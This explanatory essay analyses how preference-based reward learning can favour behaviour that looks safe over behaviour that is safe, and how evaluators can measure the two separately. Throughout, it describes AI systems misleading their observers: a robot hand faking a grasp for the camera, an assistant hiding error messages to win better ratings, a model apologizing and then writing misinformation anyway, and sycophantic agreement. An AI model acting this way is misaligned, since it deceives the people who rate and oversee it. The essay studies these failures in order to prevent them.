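# When Learned Rewards Favor Looking Safe over Being Safe: Measuring the Two and Keeping Them Apart

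## What it means to look safe without being safe

Developers of robots and language models often cannot write down a rule for good behavior, but people can recognize it more easily than they can define it, so developers train the system on people's judgments. A person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. After several hundred such choices, a program can predict which attempts people will prefer, and the system learns to produce more of those. But people judge what they can see, and a robot's smooth movement or a chatbot's apology can make behavior look safe without lowering the chance of harm.

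OpenAI's 2017 announcement *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case that involved no danger to anyone. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people compared its attempts as seen through a camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...". Training rewarded whatever people approved of, and they approved of what looked like a grasp, so actually holding the object earned nothing extra. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The announcement doesn't report how often the hand did this.

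### How comparisons become a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind, describes in full the method used to train the hand. A simulated robot starts by moving more or less at random. Software cuts the movement into clips one or two seconds long and shows a person two at a time. The person marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or skips the pair as impossible to compare. Each judgment of which clip is better is called a preference comparison, and the person or model that makes it is called the observer.

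A second program, the reward model, learns to score every moment of behavior. Training adjusts the scores until the clip that the observer chose usually has the higher total. The difference between two clips' totals then predicts which clip a person will pick, which Christiano and colleagues compare to the way the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. The score therefore predicts approval, and it reflects safety only as far as observers could see safety in the clip and cared about it when they chose.

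The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score. The policy, the rule by which the system chooses what to do, tries out actions. The reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. New clips go back to the observer, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do a backflip this way from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. Across the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and only the reward model scored the rest.

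The method makes some allowance for careless observers by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but anyone watching the hand through that camera was likely to misjudge depth in the same direction. More comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the reward model's mistake.

Language models are trained in much the same way, with whole answers in place of video clips. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer and a warm one both recommend practice and rest,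 but the warm one first acknowledges the stress. Preference training is now one part of how developers finish a language model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Robotics also still relies on comparisons. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists several later robot studies that, like the 2017 work, learn a reward from pairs of clips. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used 100 comparisons by a single expert to help train a real humanoid robot. The expert saw each pair side by side from three viewpoints, a sensible precaution after the camera problem in 2017. The expert was asked to pick the attempt that did the task better while also showing "cleaner grasps, smoother motion, and safer contacts". Each label combines these four criteria into one answer, so if the smoother attempt also had the rougher contact,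 the label does not show which criterion decided the choice. After two rounds of training, the robot's success at passing a plate between its hands rose from 53% to 96%. This is a large gain, but a success rate does not measure whether the contacts became safer.

### Actual risk, perceived safety and reassuring cues

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so actual risk is probability times severity, whatever anyone believes about it. The guide counts a product as safe when its remaining risk is tolerable. People often misread "safe" as meaning free of every hazard, which no product is. The guide recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet",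 because people may take the second name as a guarantee.

Perceived safety is how safe a person judges or feels a behavior to be. Researchers on human-robot interaction treat it as a separate quantity. They often use a definition from Bartneck and colleagues that covers both the danger a user perceives and the user's comfort. Perceived safety can differ from actual safety. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone working beside a robot that swings a sharp tool at high speed. The person would feel constant stress even if the robot's controls prevented any injury.

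A reassuring cue is a visible feature that raises perceived safety, whether or not it lowers actual risk. Akalin and colleagues report several from earlier experiments, including a robot turning its gaze toward the person it is approaching and an automated car's external display for informing pedestrians. In text, the cue may be an apology or a warm tone. A reassuring cue is not deceptive by definition. Some cues also lower risk, and researchers have to find out which ones do.

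### Four combinations

Behavior can look safe or unsafe whether or not it is safe. An experiment with a robot arm included safe behavior that looked safe to people and safe behavior that looked less safe. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, seated 48 people next to an arm that moved cubes while they did a sorting task. Every version of the control software obeyed the same rule: the arm must always be able to stop before a person, moving at up to two meters per second, could run into it. One version kept the arm on a fixed path and slowed it when the person came close. Another recalculated the path 20 times a second and steered around the person. Participants ranked the fixed path as the safest of four versions and the recalculated path as the least safe, with average ranks of 2.15 and 2.77, although the same rule protected them in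 both. The gap is modest, and neither heart rate nor the questionnaires showed a significant difference between these two versions.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The arm may move gently, but the child could choke on the blueberry, and the motion does not reveal that danger. By contrast, a falling humanoid can look as dangerous as it is. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a man in his thirties who was asked what had shaped his judgments of robots on the street recalled videos of a humanoid that moves "like a seizure" when it falls.

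An apology can make a text answer look safe without making it safe. Language models commonly apologize when they refuse harmful requests, and a real refusal of that kind both is safe and looks safe. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of answers and left the rest unchanged. In their example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real, a conspiracy theory about chemicals sprayed from aircraft. The altered answer apologizes, says it cannot respond, and then supplies the tweets anyway. The apology removes none of the misinformation. The study used 11 language models as judges in place of human evaluators. Most of them preferred answers with an apology to the same answers without one, and in the most extreme case the preference reached 98%.

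The hardest cell to fill for language models is safe behavior that looks unsafe. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which also analyzes mathematically what happens when observers see only part of a system's behavior, gives a simple example. An assistant tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message on the screen or send it somewhere the user will not look. A user who sees no error may assume the installation worked and prefer the assistant that hides it. The installation fails either way, so showing the error is "safe" only in the sense that the user knows about the fault and can repair it. The example concerns correctness and involves no physical harm.

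| | Looks safe | Looks unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Robot: an arm that keeps to a fixed path and slows near a person. Language model: a real refusal that opens with an apology. | Robot: an arm under the same stopping rule that keeps changing its path. Language model: an assistant that leaves an error message in view. |
| Unsafe | Robot: a smooth handover of an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Language model: harmful tweets after an apology. | Robot: a humanoid thrashing as it falls. Language model: the same tweets with no apology. |

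When behavior is visibly unsafe, people step away or switch the machine off, and observers mark it down, so their feedback discourages it. But if unsafe behavior looks safe, observers approve of it, the reward model learns to give it a high score, and the policy produces more of it. Bystanders have no reason to intervene, and supervisors may check less. Further training on the same feedback does not correct the error and may well entrench it. A robot's own account of its plans does not guarantee safety either, since Sinha and colleagues warn of robots that state a plausible plan and then act against it.

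Training also discourages safe behavior that looks unsafe, for no good reason. In Tusseyeva and colleagues' experiment, the robot arm took an average of 11.8 seconds per cube when it recalculated its path and 20.0 seconds when it followed a fixed one. A policy trained on the participants' rankings would come to favor the slower, fixed path, although the same stopping rule already protected people in both cases. The result is worse in the error message example. If users give the assistant lower ratings for showing its errors, it learns to hide them, replacing behavior that only looked bad with behavior that only looks good.

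### Why looking safe is still worth something

Perceived safety still matters, because people avoid machines that frighten them. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, call it crucial for acceptance and long-term use. People are often frightened because they don't know what a machine will do next. One woman who responded to *Robots in the City* worried about collisions because she could not tell where the humanoid or the delivery robot would go. But in an experiment by Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi with 27 participants, brief unpredictable behavior that left the robot's main function intact did not change how safe people felt.

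Readable motion can also lower actual risk. The ISO/IEC guide counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as part of the probability of that harm, and a person who can tell where an arm is going has a better chance of keeping clear of it. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that people worked more fluently with a robot whose motion clearly expressed its intent, while purely functional motion could harm coordination. Lasota and Shah found in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* that when the robot adapted its motion to the person, participants felt safer, finished about 6% sooner and kept about 15% more distance from it.

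A developer can therefore reward smooth or readable motion, as long as the reward doesn't count it as a reduction in risk. When a single score covers both appearance and safety, a robot can make up for a dangerous action with a graceful one, and nobody can tell from the score that this has happened.

### The order of work

To find out whether this has happened in a particular system, an evaluator should first measure both the actual risk and the perceived safety of the same behavior. Both measurements are needed to place the behavior in the table. The next step is to test the judge, whether a person or a model, by adding or removing a cue such as an apology, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Even if the judge passes, the trained system needs its own test, because a policy trained against the judge's scores can arrive at behavior that the judge never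 saw during the first test, and the judge may fail on it. The evaluator should then check how closely people who supervise the system or work beside it are watching, since a reassuring machine can change this. Changing the feedback comes last, because the right change depends on what went wrong. White lines were a good fix for the robot hand because its observers could not judge depth, but they would not help with the blueberry.

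## Why preference training can pay for appearance

In the robot hand experiment, the observers answered honestly and nobody programmed the hand to fake a grasp. The problem arose because training turns people's answers into rewards as if what they think happened is what did happen. A little algebra shows when this is harmless and when it makes a system look safer while making it more dangerous.

### From choices to returns

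The return of a behavior is the total reward it earns from start to finish. The standard choice model turns the difference between two returns into the probability that an observer will pick one behavior over the other:

Probability of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (return of X − return of Y)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, and k is the observer's choice sensitivity. Two behaviors with equal returns each win half the time. When k is 1, a behavior whose return is 1 unit higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose return is 3 units higher wins 95%. When k is 0, the observer chooses at random, regardless of the returns.

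The formula also lets us infer differences in return from preferences. If observers prefer X in 73% of comparisons, X's return must be 1 unit higher. With enough comparisons, a reward model can recover the difference between any two returns. These differences are enough to identify the best policy, since adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2023 for observers who see everything that happens.

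Lang and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their observer sees only part of what happened, such as a log file or one camera's view. The observer assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced what they saw, then averages the returns, weighted by probability. This average is the believed return, while the true return is the return of what actually happened. The observer then chooses by the same logistic formula, with believed returns in place of true ones.

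Standard training still treats each choice as a comparison of true returns, so the reward model learns the believed return instead. The policy then learns to maximize the average believed return. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same view and comparisons are unlimited.

Lang and colleagues assume that human observers average returns over every possible course of events. They acknowledge that real people don't do this. They consider the assumption generous and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real observers.

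### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a behavior is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which its true return exceeds its believed return. Each error is zero when there is no such excess. For any policy, the average overestimation error over everything it does minus the average underestimation error equals the average believed return minus the average true return.

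Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher believed return.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because correcting an underestimate sounds good. In Lang and colleagues' example, a doctoral student has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the report takes the full hour, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of the work, but they have no time left to plan.

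Their main theorem compares the policy with the highest true return to the policy with the highest believed return. If neither policy is best by both standards, and the same events always produce the same observations, then the policy with the highest believed return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the other.

The proof compares the truly best policy with the one that looks best. The one that looks best has a believed return at least as high and a lower true return, so the gap between its believed and true return is larger. Since that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, this policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The same reasoning applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse.

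Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In their own definition, that something need only be a higher believed return. The definition doesn't require intent, knowledge or planning, so a robot arm with no representation of people could count as deceptive.

### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues also give a numerical example of the software assistant that can hide its error messages. The assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 unit, and can either stop there or try to install a second package. Success brings the total to 11. A visible failure brings it to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −4 − r, where r is an added penalty because the user dislikes concealment.

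If the log contains nothing about the second package, the observer can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Let p be the probability the observer assigns to a hidden failure. The believed return is then 1 − p(5 + r), compared with −4 for a visible failure. Hiding the error looks better whenever p is less than 5/(5 + r).

Users must suspect concealment as well as dislike it for their ratings to discourage it. With a penalty of 5 units, hiding a failure stops being worthwhile only when users think there is at least a 50% chance that one was hidden. With no penalty, hiding is worthwhile if users have any doubt that a failure was hidden.

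In a companion example, the log shows nothing when an assistant successfully installs a package. If observers assume the installation succeeded, the assistant learns to skip it. Suspicious observers instead lead it to print a long log that users would rather not see, which is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues checked both examples in simulation by fitting a reward model to an artificial observer's choices and then computing the best policy under that reward model. In the first example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts. In the second, all but four settings matched the theory. These simulations confirm the algebra but don't measure how often real observers produce such failures. Experiments with trained language models address that question more directly.

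### Two robots and a blind corner

The same arithmetic applies to physical harm. Suppose two robots carry supplies through a building, and a collision does 1,000 units of harm. Robot B brakes early for corners that observers can't see around, so it looks jerky. Robot C moves smoothly. The collision rates below are invented, and the expected harm per trip is the collision rate times 1,000.

| | Robot B (jerky) | Robot C (smooth) |
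|---|---|---|
| True collision rate per trip | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Believed collision rate per trip | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| True return | −0.1 | −1 |
| Believed return | −2 | −0.2 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 0.8 |
| Underestimation error | 1.9 | 0 |

Robot C leads by 1.8 units in believed return, so with a choice sensitivity of 1, observers pick it in about 86% of comparisons. If they knew the true rates, C would trail by 0.9 units and they would pick it about 29% of the time.

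Compared with Robot B, Robot C meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It meets the first because its overestimation error (0.8 against 0) and believed return (−0.2 against −2) are both higher. It meets the second because its underestimation error (0 against 1.9) and true return (−1 against −0.1) are both lower. Training that moves a robot from B's behavior to C's adds nine collisions per 10,000 trips.

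Observers' misjudgment of B, the careful robot, distorts their preference more than their misjudgment of C. If they learned C's true crash rate but still believed B crashed once in 500 trips, they would still prefer C in 73% of comparisons. If they instead learned B's true rate but still overestimated C's safety, they would prefer C in slightly less than half. A developer who only warns observers about smooth robots could therefore leave them preferring the less safe robot.

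### Why more comparisons don't help

More comparisons would only reinforce the preference for C, as they would have reinforced the mistake about the robot hand. The share preferring C would typically land within 3 or 4 percentage points of 86% with 100 comparisons, and within half a point with 10,000. The reward model's estimate of C's lead would narrow around 1.8 units, which is wrong.

Random mistakes, by contrast, pull choices toward 50% without reversing them. If observers know the true rates but answer one question in ten by flipping a coin, they pick C about 31% of the time instead of 29%, and still pick B more often.

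According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a reward model is also likely to learn biases caused by raters' condition when they compare answers. Hiring more raters doesn't cancel such a bias if they share that condition.

Training the policy then makes the problem worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how this happens when language models learn to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Its idealized version of training multiplies the probability of each behavior by e^(b × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number b measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

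Suppose that before training, a robot behaves like B on half its trips and like C on the other half. After training with b = 1, it behaves like C on 86% of trips, and the collision rate rises from 5.5 to 8.7 per 10,000 trips. With b = 3, it behaves like C on more than 99% of trips, even though B was preferred in one comparison in seven, and the collision rate rises to almost 10.

### Facts that observers cannot see

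A system can look more or less safe than it is for different reasons. In the robot example, the camera doesn't show what is around the corner, so observers can't tell that B had a reason to brake.

Raters also can't see what will happen after an interaction ends. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes their mistakes about this from the problem that Lang and colleagues study. Someone may rate a chatbot's advice highly and learn whether it was good only after acting on it.

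Observers also have to guess how capable the system is. A clip of a car driving quickly along a cliff looks alarming unless the observer believes the car will always be that precise. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such guesses change people's preferences. Three groups compared clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another first watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video beforehand.

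Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. After attention checks and random balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safe drive reassured people or the crash alarmed them. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

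Every group saw the same clips, so the difference came from what people believed about the car. A smooth manner might also make observers more willing to approve risky maneuvers, as the video of the safe drive did, but the experiment didn't test that.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent walked across a grid with cliffs, and some of its moves went astray at random. At the highest noise level, artificial observers who assumed perfect control trained an agent that scored −8.45 on average, while observers who assumed the correct amount of noise trained one that scored −7.36. The agents trained by the overconfident observers learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. At a low noise level, however, the observers who assumed perfect control trained the better-scoring agent, 3.11 against 1.47.

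They also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting with one-step clips and error-free choices. If observers misjudge the long-run value of one action by d, the trained policy loses at most d/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. At g = 0.99 the limit is 100 times the misjudgment, so it offers little reassurance for tasks with long-lasting consequences.

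### Facts that observers see and misjudge

A second camera would show observers the corner, but they might still mistake B's braking for poor control. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this problem from missing information. In their example, a person can see every line of a mathematical proof and still lack the skill to tell whether it is correct. The believed return is wrong in the same way as before, but showing the person more won't fix it.

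Observers often have the skill to judge two options but not the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two quantities to the standard choice formula. Attention multiplies the true difference between the options, and a default adds a bias toward one option that is unrelated to its value. An even split can therefore mean that the options are equally good, or that one is much better but nobody looked closely enough to notice.

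If people consistently prefer a certain format or smooth motion, the reward model can fit that preference perfectly and include it in the score. The less safe option then scores higher whenever its extra appeal outweighs the difference in safety that people noticed.

Uneven attention can make a reward model rank options wrongly even when most observers judge every pair correctly. Xing gives an example with a best, a middle and a worst option, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Observers barely notice the best option's advantages, so it beats each of the others by a narrow margin. The middle option's advantage over the worst is easy to see, so it wins that comparison by a margin five times as large. Because the reward model has to give each option a single score, the middle option's large win lifts its score above the best option's. Checking that observers usually pick the better option therefore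 isn't enough to rule out this error.

Collecting more comparisons is a poor substitute for attention. The number of comparisons needed to find out which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention means collecting at least four times as many. If observers completely ignore the difference that matters, no number of comparisons is enough.

Xing's evidence that attention varies comes from an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, although they may have looked longer because they already favored it. The experiment tested eyesight, and nobody has shown that people judging safety differ by the same amount.

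Taste measurably affects language models. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each prompt, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. The test measured correctness, and the errors involved no physical danger.

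### Cues that happened to accompany safety

A reward model can also go wrong when every observer judged every clip correctly. Suppose that all the smooth robots in the training clips also kept a safe distance from people, and all the jerky ones came too close. Observers preferred the smooth robots because they kept their distance. But smoothness predicts those choices just as well, so the reward model has no way to identify from the data which feature mattered.

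*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a robot meant to feed a patient. Its reward model relies on a feature that only correlated with good feeding in the training data, so moving behind the patient's head scores higher than feeding the patient. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts a similar confusion in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Trained players can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

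Language-model data contain many such cues at once. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several features that correlate with quality but don't cause it, such as answer length. If a developer corrects only for length, training may rely more on another cue.

An evaluator can separate the three problems by going back to the comparisons:

- If observers change their answers after learning the missing facts, the facts were hidden.
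- If they have all the facts and still disagree with collision records or a careful expert, they are misjudging what they see.
- If their answers are right but the reward model fails on new pairs in which smoothness and distance no longer go together, it has learned the wrong cue.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarizes a mathematical study of what that check can guarantee. Training a policy on the reward model pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including actions that rarely appeared in the data.

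Suppose one training clip in 100,000 shows a robot cutting a blind corner, and the reward model overrates this maneuver by 50 units. The mistake adds only 0.0005 units to the average error. But a policy that learns to cut every blind corner receives 50 undeserved units each time.

In Lukas's chatbot version, the reward model has learned to penalize harmful answers, but it has almost never encountered one in which a cat emoji replaces every space. It could wrongly score such answers highly and still pass the average-error test, and the chatbot could then learn to write them.

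A low enough error guarantees a good policy if the training data include every possible action at least occasionally. But the rarer the rarest action is, the lower the error has to be, and in realistic systems the required level is too low to reach. Lukas and his co-authors prove that, for any fixed error level, the guarantee fails if some bad policy relies on behavior that the data barely cover. Developers often penalize a language model for straying too far from its original behavior, but the usual form of that penalty doesn't restore the guarantee.

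These worst-case results show that a reward model can pass the test and still lead to a bad policy, but not how likely training is to produce such a reward model. Lukas notes that neural networks often do better than the worst case, and it remains unclear how many real failures these results explain.

### When the gap closes

The failure is not inevitable, because believed and true returns are the same if observers see everything relevant and judge it correctly. Those observers pick Robot B in 71% of comparisons, and further comparisons only make the reward model more accurate.

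Observers who can't see everything can still judge a policy correctly on average if they allow correctly for what they can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that the average believed return equals the average true return if observers know the policy and how its surroundings work, and update their beliefs correctly. They may overrate some trips and underrate others, but these errors cancel out. In the robot example, someone who knew both collision records could rank the robots correctly without seeing around the corner.

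Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the policy. For example, if training has taught the robot to take corners faster since last month, observers who rely on last month's collision record will overrate it again.

A gap between believed and true return can also be harmless. Observers who thought both robots crashed twice as often as they do would still prefer B. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best available policy looks better than it is, and others in which a policy is the wrong choice even though it looks worse than it is. So finding that people overrate a robot's safety doesn't mean training chose the wrong behavior. To show that it did, an evaluator needs the true and believed returns of at least one alternative.

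If observers can't see enough, a developer who knows what they believe can sometimes correct for their limited view by modeling those beliefs during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had chosen a bad policy, and it led to the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the observers' choices hadn't fully determined the true returns.

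In the case that failed, the assistant kept hiding its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so observers' choices contained no information about how much they valued one kind of success over the other, and correcting for their beliefs could not recover it.

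## Measuring risk and perceived safety on the same behavior

The measurements of actual risk and perceived safety have to come from separate sources. If the people who say that a robot felt safe also decide whether it was safe, the measurements will agree whatever the robot does.

### Counting harm

The best measure of actual risk is recorded harm per unit of exposure, followed by surrogate safety measures, which record how close a system came to causing harm, and then experts' hazard labels. This order reflects how much we have to assume to use each one. Counting injuries requires no theory of how accidents happen. Surrogate measures are informative only if near misses lead to accidents, and experts can mislabel hazards.

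Exposure can be miles driven, hours of operation or the number of objects a robot has handed to someone. A fleet that doubles its mileage will usually have more crashes even if each mile is getting safer, so the raw crash count is a poor measure of risk.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes this kind of outcome data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, they had about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo did this analysis itself, using the crash reports that US regulators require. It counted crashes regardless of fault and published the report ID numbers so that other researchers can repeat the work.

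The human benchmark involves more judgment. It comes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the benchmark to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

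An outside analysis of an earlier period found nearly the same reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers examined 736 reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

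Waymo must report small bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. To make the counts comparable, coders for the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, read each account and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, although their rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did its own analysis but relied on Waymo for mileage, so the two comparisons aren't fully independent.

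A single crash rate doesn't show how severe the crashes were, so Waymo reports serious-injury crashes separately: 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. It also breaks down injury crashes by type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, which is a much smaller improvement.

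The comparison is very good evidence about the cars' actual risk, but it does not measure how safe they seemed to passengers or pedestrians.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Few evaluators have 271 million miles of data. A laboratory test might include only 200 runs, and completing them all without a collision doesn't show that the robot's collision rate is zero.

If the true collision rate is p per run, the chance of 200 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So at 95% confidence, 200 clean runs are consistent with a collision rate as high as about 1.5% per run, or three collisions per 200 runs on average. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this upper limit.

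Of the two invented supply robots, Robot B moves jerkily and collides once in 10,000 trips, while Robot C moves smoothly and collides once in 1,000. Robot B would complete 200 trips without a collision 98% of the time, and Robot C 82%, so a test of that length will usually find no collisions for either robot. It takes about 3,000 collision-free trips to rule out a collision rate as high as C's, and about 30,000 to rule out one as high as B's.

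Even these numbers hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Two hundred trips down the same empty corridor provide little evidence about safety in a crowded one. The policy also has to stay the same throughout, so the count restarts after each round of training.

The same limit affects Waymo's figures for individual cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and lists both as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, its mileage in Los Angeles would have produced about ten such crashes, so having none is strong evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta, its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles, which would have produced about two at the human rate. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious-injury crashes there about 15% of the time.

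Counting less severe events helps because they happen more often. Waymo's cars in Atlanta had about 7 injury crashes of any severity, where human drivers would have had about 56. That difference is far too large to be chance. Surrogate measures extend this idea by counting events in which nobody was hurt.

### Measuring how close it came

Time-to-collision is the gap between two objects divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot 1.5 meters from a person and approaching at 0.75 meters per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. Evaluators usually record the lowest value in each run, because an average over a long, mostly uneventful trip would hide a single dangerous moment.

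Time-to-collision misses some obvious dangers. If two cars are 5 meters apart and both traveling at 30 meters per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time-to-collision is infinite. But if the car in front brakes, the driver behind has almost no time to react. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, reflects this danger. In this example, it is 0.17 seconds.

Stopping distance is how far a machine travels after it starts to brake. It equals the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples it. A robot that moves at 0.75 meters per second and can decelerate at 1 meter per second squared needs 0.28 meters to stop. If it takes half a second to react, it travels another 0.38 meters before braking begins. The physical margin is the gap minus the stopping distance and any distance traveled while reacting. With a gap of 1.5 meters, the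 margin is 1.22 meters if the robot reacts instantly and 0.84 meters with the half-second delay.

Nobody knows exactly how small these numbers can get before a situation becomes unsafe. He, Happee and Wang (2023) note in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* that the thresholds for surrogate measures lack empirical support. An evaluator can still use the measures to compare two versions of a robot under the same conditions, but it's much harder to justify claiming that a time-to-collision of 2 seconds is safe and 1.9 isn't. Neither time-to-collision nor stopping distance accounts for how severe a collision would be, so a foam toy and a forklift with the same gap and speed get the same time-to-collision.

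Combining several surrogates into one score can also hide risk. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, describe an older danger index that multiplies a distance term by a speed term. It assigns no risk to a robot that has stopped within arm's reach of someone, because the speed term is zero, even though the robot might start moving again. They also object to averaging scores over everyone in a room. If nine people are well out of the way and score 1, while a tenth is about to be hit and scores 0, the average is still 0.9. Their own method stays close to the lowest score in the group and gives about 0.02 in this example.

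Evaluators should also check how a surrogate was validated. Researchers often use time-to-collision and similar quantities to predict how much risk drivers feel, and a measure validated only against people's ratings belongs on the perceived side of the comparison. One model that He and colleagues describe, based on 18 simulator events, predicts how drivers will rate the risk, from 0 to 10, when a car merges in front of them. Halving the smallest gap raises the predicted rating by 1.7 points. But the model also adds 0.47 points if the driver is a woman and subtracts 0.38 for every ten years of holding a license. It can therefore give different scores to people in the same event, which is appropriate for a model of perceived risk but not for a measure of the event itself.

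### Asking experts, and testing language models

Some dangers don't show up in distance or speed. A robot arm that gently hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old could score perfectly on every measure described so far. Someone who knows about choking has to label this hazard.

Expert labels come last because they are still judgments, and a smooth video can sway an expert too. To reduce this influence, the experts can label the hazard from the facts of the case, such as the object, the forces involved and the child's age, before they see any footage. They should rate probability and severity separately. At least two should work independently so that the evaluator can report how often they agree. None should be among the observers whose feedback trained the system.

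Language models need different measures, although a similar ranking applies:

- **Executed tests** check what happened. If an assistant says it installed a package, the evaluator runs the package.
- **Known answers** work for factual questions and calculations, where the evaluator can compare the response with a reference.
- **Content labels** record what a response contains. In the example of the apology followed by ten chemtrails tweets, the labeler would remove the apology and ask whether the tweets are there.

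Running tests and checking answers against known ones mostly measure correctness. An answer can be wrong without endangering anyone, and accurate instructions for making a poison are dangerous because they are accurate. Content labels come closer to measuring safety, but they don't show whether anyone would act on the text or what would happen if they did.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 test prompts, up to about 1.5% of its answers to similar prompts could still be harmful, or 15,000 in a million.

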